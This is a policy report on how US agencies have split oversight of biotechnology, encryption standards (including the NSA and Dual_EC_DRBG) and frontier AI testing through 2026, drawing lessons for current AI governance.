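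A committee of senior officials from the agencies chose two kinds of microbes for full review. The first kind combined genes from different genera, which are groups of closely related species. The second belonged to a disease-causing species or contained genes from one. For most other microbes, the EPA would require only a report. The way a microbe was made therefore still affected how it was regulated, even though the general principle was to look at the product.

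The science office said existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than a new statute could. It also saw no practical way to write a single statute, because the products had so many different uses.

The dispute lasted just under 18 months, from the proposal of December 1984 to the framework of June 1986. The framework took effect at once and has remained in place under every administration since, so it is both the interim and the durable settlement. The Foundation on Economic Trends challenged it too, but a judge dismissed the case because the group had not shown a concrete injury. Later presidents updated the framework without changing its basic structure. The Obama White House, for example, described its update as "clarifying current roles and responsibilities".

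The plan probably lasted because it required so little change from the agencies. Each kept the products it already regulated, and no congressional committee lost oversight of an agency's work to another committee.

### One corn plant, three agencies

On 9 November 2026 the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) announced a petition from Pioneer, a seed company. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Pioneer had engineered corn to make a protein that protects it from certain caterpillars. All three agencies have jurisdiction over corn like this.

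| Agency | How it classifies the corn | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | A possible plant pest | Whether the corn could injure other plants or spread plant disease |
| EPA | A plant that produces a pesticide | Whether the protein is safe for people and the environment, and how much may remain in food |
| FDA | Food and animal feed | Whether the rest of the corn is as safe to eat as ordinary corn |

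APHIS found in its draft assessment that Pioneer's corn was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified variety. The EPA, not APHIS, judges whether the protein is safe in food. The FDA's review is formally voluntary, but companies normally go through it because the FDA can act against unsafe food later.

The 1986 chart of agencies did not list the EPA under plants, and it listed engineered pesticides only as microbes. When companies began putting insecticidal genes into crops, the EPA applied its pesticide law to them and issued specific rules in 2001, neither of which required amending a statute.

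### StarLink

StarLink was a corn variety that made an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. In May 1998 the EPA licensed it for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. According to FAS's *StarLink Corn*, the protein resisted heat and did not break down easily in the gut, which suggested it might cause allergies, and tests had been inconclusive.

The company, farmers and grain dealers were responsible for keeping StarLink out of food. But corn pollen drifts between fields, and American grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups sent store-bought Taco Bell taco shells to a laboratory in Iowa, which found StarLink DNA in them. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a percent of the country's corn acreage.

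Food companies recalled their products, and the maker, Aventis, gave up its license. CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agriculture college, estimates that recalls, buybacks and lawsuits cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the American corn crop lost 7% of its value for at least a year. After the recalls made the news, people began reporting illnesses to the FDA. The CDC, the federal public health agency, investigated and found no evidence that an allergy to Cry9C was responsible.

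All three agencies had some power over StarLink. The EPA had set the condition on its use. The Department of Agriculture had already released the plant from its rules because the danger was not to other plants. The FDA could remove illegal food from the market but was not testing for Cry9C. None routinely checked where the grain went, so a campaign group found the problem first.

The EPA afterward closed this particular gap by no longer licensing crops for feed alone, a restriction that nobody could enforce.

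### A salmon regulated as a drug

The agencies had laws written for pesticides and food to apply to StarLink, but Congress has never passed a law designed to regulate engineered animals. Vence's *FDA OKs GM Salmon* describes how AquaBounty Technologies made a fast-growing Atlantic salmon by adding a growth hormone gene from Chinook salmon and, to help switch that gene on, DNA from a fish called the ocean pout.

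The FDA regulated the fish under its animal drug law, which covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA was such an article. The FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) therefore approves "a single copy" of a stretch of DNA, at one location, in one line of salmon.

Nature News' *Salmon is first transgenic animal to win US approval for food* (2015) said the approval followed two decades of regulatory limbo. The drug definition was one cause of the delay. The FDA also did not formally adopt its approach to engineered animals until 2009, and it had to consider whether the fish might escape. It allowed the company to raise them only in tanks on land, at two sites. A federal judge upheld the FDA's power over engineered animals in 2019, but ruled a year later that the agency had not properly studied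 what would happen if salmon escaped and survived in the wild.

The same definition could have covered the GloFish, an aquarium fish that scientists in Singapore engineered to glow. It is hard to see why inserted DNA would be a drug in a salmon but not in a GloFish. Yet in 2003 the FDA let the GloFish go on sale without a review because people would not eat it and the agency saw no added danger to the environment. The decision may have been sensible, but it shows how much depended on the FDA's choice.

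### The plant rule and the 2024 ruling

The Department of Agriculture's plant rules had a similar weakness. Since 1987 the department had regulated engineered plants mainly when developers used a plant pest to make them. That covered most early crops, because developers usually carried genes into plants with a soil bacterium that causes plant tumors. But a developer could avoid the rule by using another method. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because the company had shot the genes into the plant's cells and used no DNA from a plant pest.

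The Department of Agriculture replaced this approach in 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals (The Daily Intake, *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule*, 2025). The new rule exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. For other plants, the department would consider what the new traits might do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the department no longer had to assess every new engineered variety.

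On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California threw out the new rule because it found that the department had not adequately justified the changes. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* notes that the court did not apply its decision retroactively, partly because the department had already exempted at least 99 plants.

The department restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the department used them in August 2026 to deregulate an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight, a fungal disease. APHIS also now argues that it does not have to study environmental effects before granting such petitions, because in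 2023 Congress narrowed the duty that had stopped the frost experiment in 1984.

In May 2026 the department asked the public what should replace the restored rule. According to MoFo's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* (2026), the questions suggested that the department might stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones. WSSA's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the Weed Science Society of America's website, urged the department to keep its specialized review.

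The 2024 ruling changed what one agency reviews but not how the three agencies divide the work. That continuity may not help developers much. They have known since 1986 which agency to ask about an engineered plant, but the answer they could expect has changed twice since 2020.

### Where meat production begins

Cell-cultured meat raised the same kind of question about jurisdiction, though it does not have to involve genetic engineering. A company takes a sample of cells from an animal and grows them in a tank of nutrients, where they multiply and develop into muscle or fat. Workers remove the cells from the tank at harvest, then process and package them much like other meat.

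In June 2018 the FDA claimed jurisdiction over meat grown from animal cells, and the Department of Agriculture replied that meat was its own responsibility. On 7 March 2019 they signed an agreement under which the FDA supervises the collection and growth of the cells, and the department's meat inspectors take over at harvest.

Harvest made sense as the boundary because it is the nearest equivalent to slaughter, where the department's inspectors usually begin their work. The FDA had more experience with growing cells, which drug companies also do. According to FSIS, the department's meat inspection service, the FDA stays in charge throughout for most seafood and for game, which the department does not normally inspect.

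Hogan Lovells' *USDA and FDA settle jurisdiction over products derived from livestock and poultry* (2019) noted that the agreement did not settle who had jurisdiction at the moment of harvest. The agencies still used it. The FDA completed its first review of a product in November 2022, and the Department of Agriculture let the first two companies begin sales in June 2023. By then a different president was in office. The dispute took about nine months to settle, and the March 2019 agreement counts as durable. It does not bind the states, however, and Florida banned the sale of cell-cultured meat in 2024.

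### The agreement the FDA would not sign

In December 2020 the Department of Agriculture proposed to take over most regulation of engineered farm animals from the FDA. Morgan Lewis' *USDA's Proposal to Take Back Regulatory Oversight of GM Animals from FDA* (2021) explains that the department would have judged whether the animals were safe to eat and how they might affect the environment. The FDA would have continued to regulate engineered seafood.

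FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn refused to sign an MOU on the transfer. Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue signed it anyway on 13 January 2021, a week before the administration ended. Brett Giroir, the assistant health secretary, signed for the health department, which includes the FDA. Hahn said publicly that the FDA had "no intention of abdicating our public health mandate", according to Agri-Pulse's *New MOU aims to give USDA authority over GE animals*. Food & Beverage Insider's *Ag industry, consumer advocates split over USDA animal biotech proposal* cited a report that the FDA's career lawyers had also objected.

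The health department had some basis for overruling Hahn, since the drug law gives its powers to the health secretary, who delegates them to the FDA. But the transfer could not happen until the Department of Agriculture wrote rules and built a program to take over the work. *Trump USDA and FDA Spar Over Regulation of Genetically Engineered Animals*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concluded that the MOU had no legal significance unless the Biden administration accepted it. New officials could therefore stop the transfer by not writing the rules.

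The FDA appears to have kept regulating genetically modified livestock throughout, so the dispute has no clear end date. In March 2021 the new administration was reviewing the agreement, according to GMWatch's *Agreement on regulation of genetically modified livestock under review* (2021), and Inside Health Policy reported that the FDA was still regulating the animals. The FDA cleared gene-edited cattle in 2022. In April 2025, after Trump had returned to office, it approved a gene-edited pig that resists a common virus, again under the animal drug law.

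The agreement on cultured meat gave the FDA and the Department of Agriculture roles that suited their existing powers, and both agencies supported it. Independent Ag Network's *FDA, USDA Sign MOU to Jointly Oversee Cell-Based Meat* (2019) reported that cultured-meat companies and livestock producers largely supported it too. The 2021 agreement required the FDA to give up work it wanted to keep, and the officials who signed it were about to leave office. Signing it earlier might have given the Department of Agriculture time to write its rules, but the department would still have needed cooperation from the FDA, which thought the transfer was a mistake.

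### Was it better than a new law?

Defenders of the 1986 framework can point to its speed. Because it relied on existing laws, as the White House has largely done in coordinating AI policy, companies learned how they would be regulated before they had crops to sell. The framework was also flexible enough to cover pesticide-producing corn, and it used agencies that already employed specialists in drugs, pesticides and plant disease, whom a new biotechnology agency would have had to recruit.

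Critics objected from the start that the old laws did not fit biotechnology. Fogelman argued that Congress had designed none of them for it, so they left gaps as well as overlaps. Within a month of publication, representatives of two scientific societies warned that some harmful products might avoid a full review. In a history of the regulations, Hoffmann similarly objected that the definitions of microbes let some organisms escape scrutiny altogether. In a 1989 panel discussion with Glass and colleagues, *Enforcement of Regulations*, Edward Lee Rogers, the lawyer who had represented the plaintiffs in *Heckler*, doubted that those definitions were workable.

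The lawn grass case supports the critics' claim that products can escape review, and the salmon case supports their claim about strained definitions. The evidence that people were harmed is much weaker, since even StarLink led to no confirmed illness. Congress might also have taken years to pass a new statute, with several committees competing to write it. But the framework was supposed to change as the agencies gained experience, by legislation if necessary. Forty years later, the FDA still regulates engineered farm animals under a law written for drugs.

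## Computer security and encryption: the NSA and the Commerce Department

The White House's 1986 biotechnology plan lasted partly because each agency kept the work it already did. In 1984, by contrast, the same White House had given the National Security Agency (NSA) power over computer security work that belonged to the Commerce Department, and Congress passed a law to take that power back. Both the NSA and the Commerce Department now test AI models.

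The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's secrets. Its civilian counterpart was the National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department laboratory that Congress renamed NIST in 1988. Commerce became responsible for federal computer standards in 1965.

The NSA and the Commerce Department disagreed over encryption, which scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Good encryption protects bank transfers, but it also protects messages that the NSA wants to read.

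### The 1984 directive

On 17 September 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for computer security, with power to "review and approve all standards". The Commerce Department could publish only the computer security standards that a steering group of senior officials approved. The directive covered classified information as well as unclassified information whose loss might harm national security. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memo in which Clinton Brooks, an aide to the NSA's director, wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

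*Computer Security Act of 1987* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1987) describes a GAO survey of 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies, which found all of them vulnerable to fraud and abuse. In his testimony for GAO, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, Reed (1985) therefore called the directive a step in the right direction. But he warned that it might extend to flight safety data at the FAA and monetary policy data at the Federal Reserve. He also expected confusion about who was in charge, because existing laws gave much of the same work to civilian agencies.

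In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that went further. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) defined "sensitive" broadly enough to include agricultural and personal information. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. The company that ran the Nexis news database feared that the NSA would restrict what it could sell.

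Banks also complained about the NSA's announcement that it would not recertify the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after 1988. The Bureau had published DES in 1977, and banks used it to protect transfers. A Bank of America manager said the announcement had already slowed the spread of encryption in finance.

Representative Dan Glickman, who sponsored the bill to reverse the directive, objected because the White House had avoided the public notice that a regulation requires by calling the policy a national security directive. Poindexter's successor withdrew the 1986 policy in March 1987 while negotiating with the committees over Glickman's bill, but NSDD-145 remained in effect.

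### What the 1987 act assigned

The NSA's director, William Odom, argued that the bill would duplicate work his agency was already doing. Kammer supported it because it would remove a potential conflict with the NSA. Congress passed it in December 1987, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the Bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers. Classified, military, and intelligence systems stayed outside its jurisdiction. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable. The Secretary of Commerce could make the standards compulsory for agencies. Only the president could overrule the secretary, and doing so required telling two congressional committees and publishing a notice.

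The act still gave the NSA a role. Agencies had to send their security plans to both the NSA and the Bureau for comment, and the NSA got at least one seat on a new advisory board. But the House committee wrote that the Bureau had final authority over standards for sensitive information.

### The memorandum of 1989

On 23 March 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding on how they would carry out the act.

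| Subject | The act | The memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's advice | NIST decides how far to follow it | A group with three members from each agency reviews security techniques before the public sees them |
| Objections to a standard | The president can disapprove it, with notice to Congress | After 60 days without agreement, either agency can appeal to the two cabinet secretaries, and the issue can go on to the president |
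| Work during an objection | No provision for a delay | All action stops until someone resolves the issue |
| Testing secure systems | NIST develops ways to check that its standards work | NIST accepts the NSA's ratings without further evaluation |

Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testified for GAO to a House subcommittee that the memorandum seemed to give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended. He pointed out that the president could now block a standard before the Secretary of Commerce issued it, without Congress hearing about it. The memorandum also listed research for the NSA but no corresponding research for NIST. Socolar acknowledged that it did not legally bind the secretary, who could still exercise strong control.

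The agencies replied that December in a letter reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). They said appeals could cover only techniques whose publication might seriously harm national security, mainly in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. NIST normally involved the public years before it issued a standard, so an objection at the end would come too late to keep a technique secret. They denied that the NSA had a veto.

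The argument about timing is good because nobody can withdraw a technique once it is public. But in the same letter, the agencies promised that Commerce would never act while a technical dispute might endanger national security. If the NSA could raise such a dispute, it had little need for a formal veto. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, concluded that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA "much more authority than the act itself had granted or envisioned".

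### Staff and money

NIST had little capacity to resist. Its computer security program had 17 full-time staff and $1 million from Congress in fiscal 1988. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the agency's new duties would cost $4 million to $5 million a year. Congress provided $2.7 million for the whole program in 1989, and its annual funding did not reach $4 million until 1994, by which time the program had about 38 staff. From 1990, between 30% and 40% of the program's funding came from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department.

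The NSA's total budget was secret, but histories of the period put its unclassified computer security program alone at about 300 people and $40 million in 1987, compared with 16 people and $1.1 million for the Bureau's. The NSA figures exclude its codebreakers, whose knowledge NIST needed most when it judged an encryption method.

### The digital signature standard

A digital signature shows who sent an electronic document and whether anyone has changed it. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The best-known method, RSA, could also encrypt messages and help two strangers agree on a secret key.

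The Bureau had asked for proposals for a public-key standard in 1982 but dropped the project at the NSA's request. NIST resumed work on a standard in 1989 through the working group that the memorandum had created. According to GAO, NIST's members initially preferred RSA because it could both encrypt data and produce digital signatures. The group instead chose a signature-only method developed with NSA funding. NIST proposed it in 1991, and critics complained that its 512-bit keys were too weak. NIST and the NSA raised the maximum key length to 1,024 bits, and Commerce issued the standard in May 1994.

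NIST had its own reason to avoid RSA. The algorithm was patented, and NIST wanted a standard that anyone could use for free. But the patent does not explain why NIST abandoned the 1982 project, when RSA's owner was willing to negotiate. GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that national security and law enforcement concerns were driving NIST's important decisions on such standards. The NSA said that the documents released from the working group gave an incomplete picture and that NIST's managers had agreed with the NSA's approach.

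NIST also depended on the NSA to revise the standard. In a defense of the standard published in the PRIVACY Forum, an online digest, the NSA said it had designed changes to meet NIST's requests for a less centralized system.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. NIST held one part and the Treasury Department the other. With that legal authority, police could obtain both parts and combine them to decrypt a call.

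The NSA designed the chip's encryption method and kept it classified, so outside experts could not examine it freely. The NSA's director said the agency's work with NIST and the FBI on such a system had grown out of the 1989 working group. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie complained that a Commerce standard seemed to be "under the effective control of a Department of Defense agency".

NIST managed the key system and estimated that it would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The annual cost was more than three times what Congress gave NIST for all its computer security work in 1994.

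Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption while defeating the part that gave the police access. NIST had stored keys for about 17,000 chips by June 1994, but Clipper never found a commercial market.

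### Who could export encryption

Federal law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad, and the NSA reviewed applications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the executive branch had held broad authority from Congress over peacetime exports since 1949.

From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export some software with 40-bit keys. DES used 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as many guesses to search. Companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad or gave up foreign sales. In 1994 an industry survey found 763 encryption products from companies in at least 33 countries, and Congress was also shown DES software bought from Denmark, Germany and Russia. The NSA answered that its intelligence work depended on understanding foreign communications. The export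 controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption, but the government published little evidence of how much.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department. Commerce still restricted exports at first. It let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would allow the government to recover keys. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licenses, and the NSA kept its influence through the Defense Department.

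By then Daniel Bernstein was in court over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department had told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued in February 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code was speech under the First Amendment. Bernstein also won against Commerce's new rules, which let people export a printed book of source code but not the same code on a disk. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld his victory by two votes to one in May 1999. In September the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which set the panel's ruling aside.

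The administration had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the controls. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell most encryption products abroad, with keys of any length, after one technical review. People could post public source code online if they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit returned Bernstein's case to the trial court without deciding it.

The litigation probably added pressure for the change, but there were other reasons. More than 250 House members had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls, and foreign products were making the controls less useful. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA itself supported looser controls in the late 1990s.

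### Two ways to write a standard

By 1997, NIST needed a replacement for DES, because computers were becoming fast enough to try every 56-bit key. The next year a privacy group built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. This time NIST held a public competition. Cryptographers from around the world submitted methods, and NIST accepted 15 for review. The competitors and other experts tried to break them at open conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose a method by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

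The NSA advised NIST during the AES competition and tested the finalists' hardware performance, but it did not design the winner. In 2003 it approved AES for classified information. The open process gave NIST the work of many experts it could not have hired, and anyone could check their findings.

NIST was much less careful with Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random number generators in a standard it published in 2006. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had promoted the generator and supplied two constants for it, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is extremely hard.

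The generator starts each step with a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the result, then uses *sP* to produce the secret number for the next step. If whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, they can guess the few missing bits of *sQ*, usually 16, and multiply each candidate by *e*. The correct candidate gives *e*(*sQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and every later output. Anyone without *e* sees numbers that look close to random.

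In 2004 a NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, asked where *Q* had come from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that the generator could contain a back door, but NIST left the generator in the standard.

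In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and formally removed it in 2015. Nobody has published *e*, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is circumstantial, though strong. Others could exploit the weakness too. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that someone had replaced the firewalls' *Q* with a different point.

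NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had happened. The experts, who included RSA's co-inventor Ronald Rivest, reported in July 2014. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more openly. They said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a policy of identifying the NSA's contributions to its standards.

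### The NSA's case

The NSA had serious arguments for a role in civilian standards. Kammer told Congress in 1994 that it made technical and economic sense to use the agency with the world's foremost cryptographic skills. The NSA also warned that a civilian agency might unknowingly publish something useful to foreign governments or criminals.

The NSA also helped civilian encryption. When IBM designed DES in the 1970s, the NSA persuaded the company that a shorter key was enough, which later made DES easier to break, but it indirectly helped design the tables that DES uses to scramble data. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack, and DES resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had already known about the technique and kept it secret. A civilian agency without the NSA's help might have approved a weaker design.

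Dual_EC_DRBG made that argument much harder to accept. The NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 warning was "regrettable". NIST could not easily tell whether the NSA was strengthening a standard or protecting its own ability to break it.

### How far the statute protected NIST

The 1987 act preserved NIST's formal authority. In July 1990, a presidential directive replaced NSDD-145 and limited the NSA's authority to national security systems. *Computer Security Roles of NIST and NSA*, a NIST bulletin, directed agencies to NIST for help with unclassified systems. EPIC reports that in the mid-1990s a government security board recommended putting all federal computer security under the NSA, but that did not happen. Congress replaced the act in 2002 and kept the basic division of authority between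 the two agencies.

The computer security dispute lasted just under three years and four months, from the directive of September 1984 to the act of January 1988. The act was both the interim and the durable settlement. The memorandum changed how the agencies applied the act but could not amend it. The export dispute has no clear starting date, because Commerce never formally denied the State Department's power. The president's order of November 1996 moved commercial encryption export licensing to Commerce, and the rules of January 2000 are still the basis of a more permissive system.

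NIST's legal right to reject the NSA's advice was much less useful when it had too few people to judge that advice. The clearest evidence is the digital signature standard, where NIST had an alternative it liked but adopted the NSA's method and relied on the NSA to help revise it. More staff would probably have helped but would not have been enough. Kelsey asked the right question about Dual_EC_DRBG two years before NIST published the algorithm, and public warnings followed a year after publication. NIST still deferred to the NSA until the 2013 disclosures made that position impossible to defend.

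## Who oversees AI in the United States in December 2026

Congress has not put any agency in charge of AI in general. Federal officials have relied on powers Congress granted over exports, military purchasing and consumer fraud, and have asked companies to cooperate voluntarily where those powers don't apply. NIST's AI testing center has about $10 million a year, and no law requires companies to show it anything. It is in a weaker position than NIST was in civilian computer security, where the agency had legal authority but too few experts to use it well.

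The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its main job is to test frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time.

### What each body can demand

| Body | What it can compel | What it can only request | Legal basis |
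|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Nothing | Models to test | Agreements with developers |
| NSA | Security measures on classified and military networks | Early access to models | Presidential directives |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency in Homeland Security | Security fixes at civilian federal agencies | Access to models and help finding software flaws | A 2014 law on federal information security |
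| Treasury | Nothing specific to AI models | Companies' help in sharing and fixing software flaws | Executive Order 14409 |
| White House offices | Cooperation from other executive agencies, if the president backs them | Anything from a company | The president's authority over the executive branch |
| Pentagon | Terms for its suppliers, including the exclusion of a risky one | Anything from a company that does not want its business | Procurement law |
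| Commerce's export control office | A license before a company shares controlled technology with foreigners | Restraint in purely domestic use | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

Export control is the strongest of these powers. A company that breaks the rules can face criminal charges, and sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But the 2018 law is about national security and foreign policy, so it would be an odd basis for an order against a model that mainly endangered American users.

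Other agencies can act when AI is used in something they already regulate. The FDA can demand evidence before a company sells software that diagnoses disease, and it has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, but it can order recalls. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

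The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers about AI. It can also order companies to answer questions, as it did in 2025 with seven firms whose chatbots act as companions. The SEC protects investors, and in 2024 two investment advisers paid it a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC claim that hiring software had automatically rejected older applicants. In 2025 the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints based only on a practice's unequal results, even though an employer's software may favor one group without the employer knowing.

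The authority of these five agencies depends on a particular use of AI or a particular claim about it. None of them can inspect a general-purpose model just because it might help someone attack a power grid.

### How Commerce lost the lead on testing

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to make developers report to the federal government on their largest models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

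The testing center survived because companies took part voluntarily. In 2024, agreements with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover every frontier company.

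In April 2026 the center got a new director, who lost the job within days. In May it announced further testing agreements with developers, and the announcement was then deleted. The deletion did not by itself cancel the agreements, but the White House was about to give other agencies the lead.

On 2 June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose some of those partners together.

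The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test. Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of the offices that the three lead agencies have to consult. The order does not explain why it puts Treasury in charge of any of this work. It also tells the department to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and fix them. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

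The classified test measures only how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might therefore never count as covered. The Congressional Research Service saw the order's focus on cybersecurity as part of an apparent shift from aligning AI systems with human values to protecting those systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

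### Does a new model need approval?

The order's section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet within weeks of the order, OpenAI was waiting for the government's permission to release a model.

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available at launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model widely available as fast as it could. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission to do so. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described this as "formalizing the practice of government approval" for frontier models.

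"Formalizing" is too strong a word, because the government issued no rule and published no standard for the model to meet. A company that thought officials were wrong to hold up its product would find it hard to sue, because officially it had agreed to wait. But the think tank is right about the practice, since a large American developer that refused such a request would be defying a government that can restrict its exports and cancel its contracts.

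So release needs approval in practice, at least for a leading American model that worries the security agencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The practice probably reaches few other developers, because a small company might never hear from the NSA and a foreign one has less to lose by ignoring the agency.

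### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He also met the heads of the main AI companies that day. He said they had signed a voluntary accord, and he asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were following the accord.

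The following Sunday, 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. By 8 November, the White House had said that Trump had formally established it.

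No act of Congress created the Force, so it has only the authority that a president can give to a committee of officials. It can coordinate agencies and tell them what the president wants, but it cannot fine companies or write rules that bind them. Its members keep the powers of their own jobs, but Clayton's job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Ferguson can use the FTC's powers only for the purposes in the FTC's statute.

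The Force's first firm demand was for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to a 4 December report by Hashim and colleagues. No federal statute requires a developer to have an auditor, licenses the auditors or specifies what they should look for. There is no federal law on AI testing, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking one.

The deadline could still have legal consequences. If a company told the public that an outside auditor had checked its model when none had, the FTC could sue it for deception, much as it can sue a broadband provider that breaks a promise about its network. A company that made no promise would be safer from the FTC but could still displease the White House.

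CAISSI, meanwhile, was becoming less independent of politics. Its second director of the year resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed.

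Critics worry that the White House could soften a finding to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money. It could use the money, since its British counterpart has about eight times its budget. The new arrangement changes little in law, because the secretary of commerce already answers to the president. The bigger problem is that CAISSI no longer publishes reports. Since the NSA's tests are classified, outsiders have few ways to tell whether an official approved a model for good reasons.

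### Agencies at odds over the same companies

By early July, an export order had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government later asked other companies to do the same. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such export orders might affect companies' willingness to comply with Order 14409.

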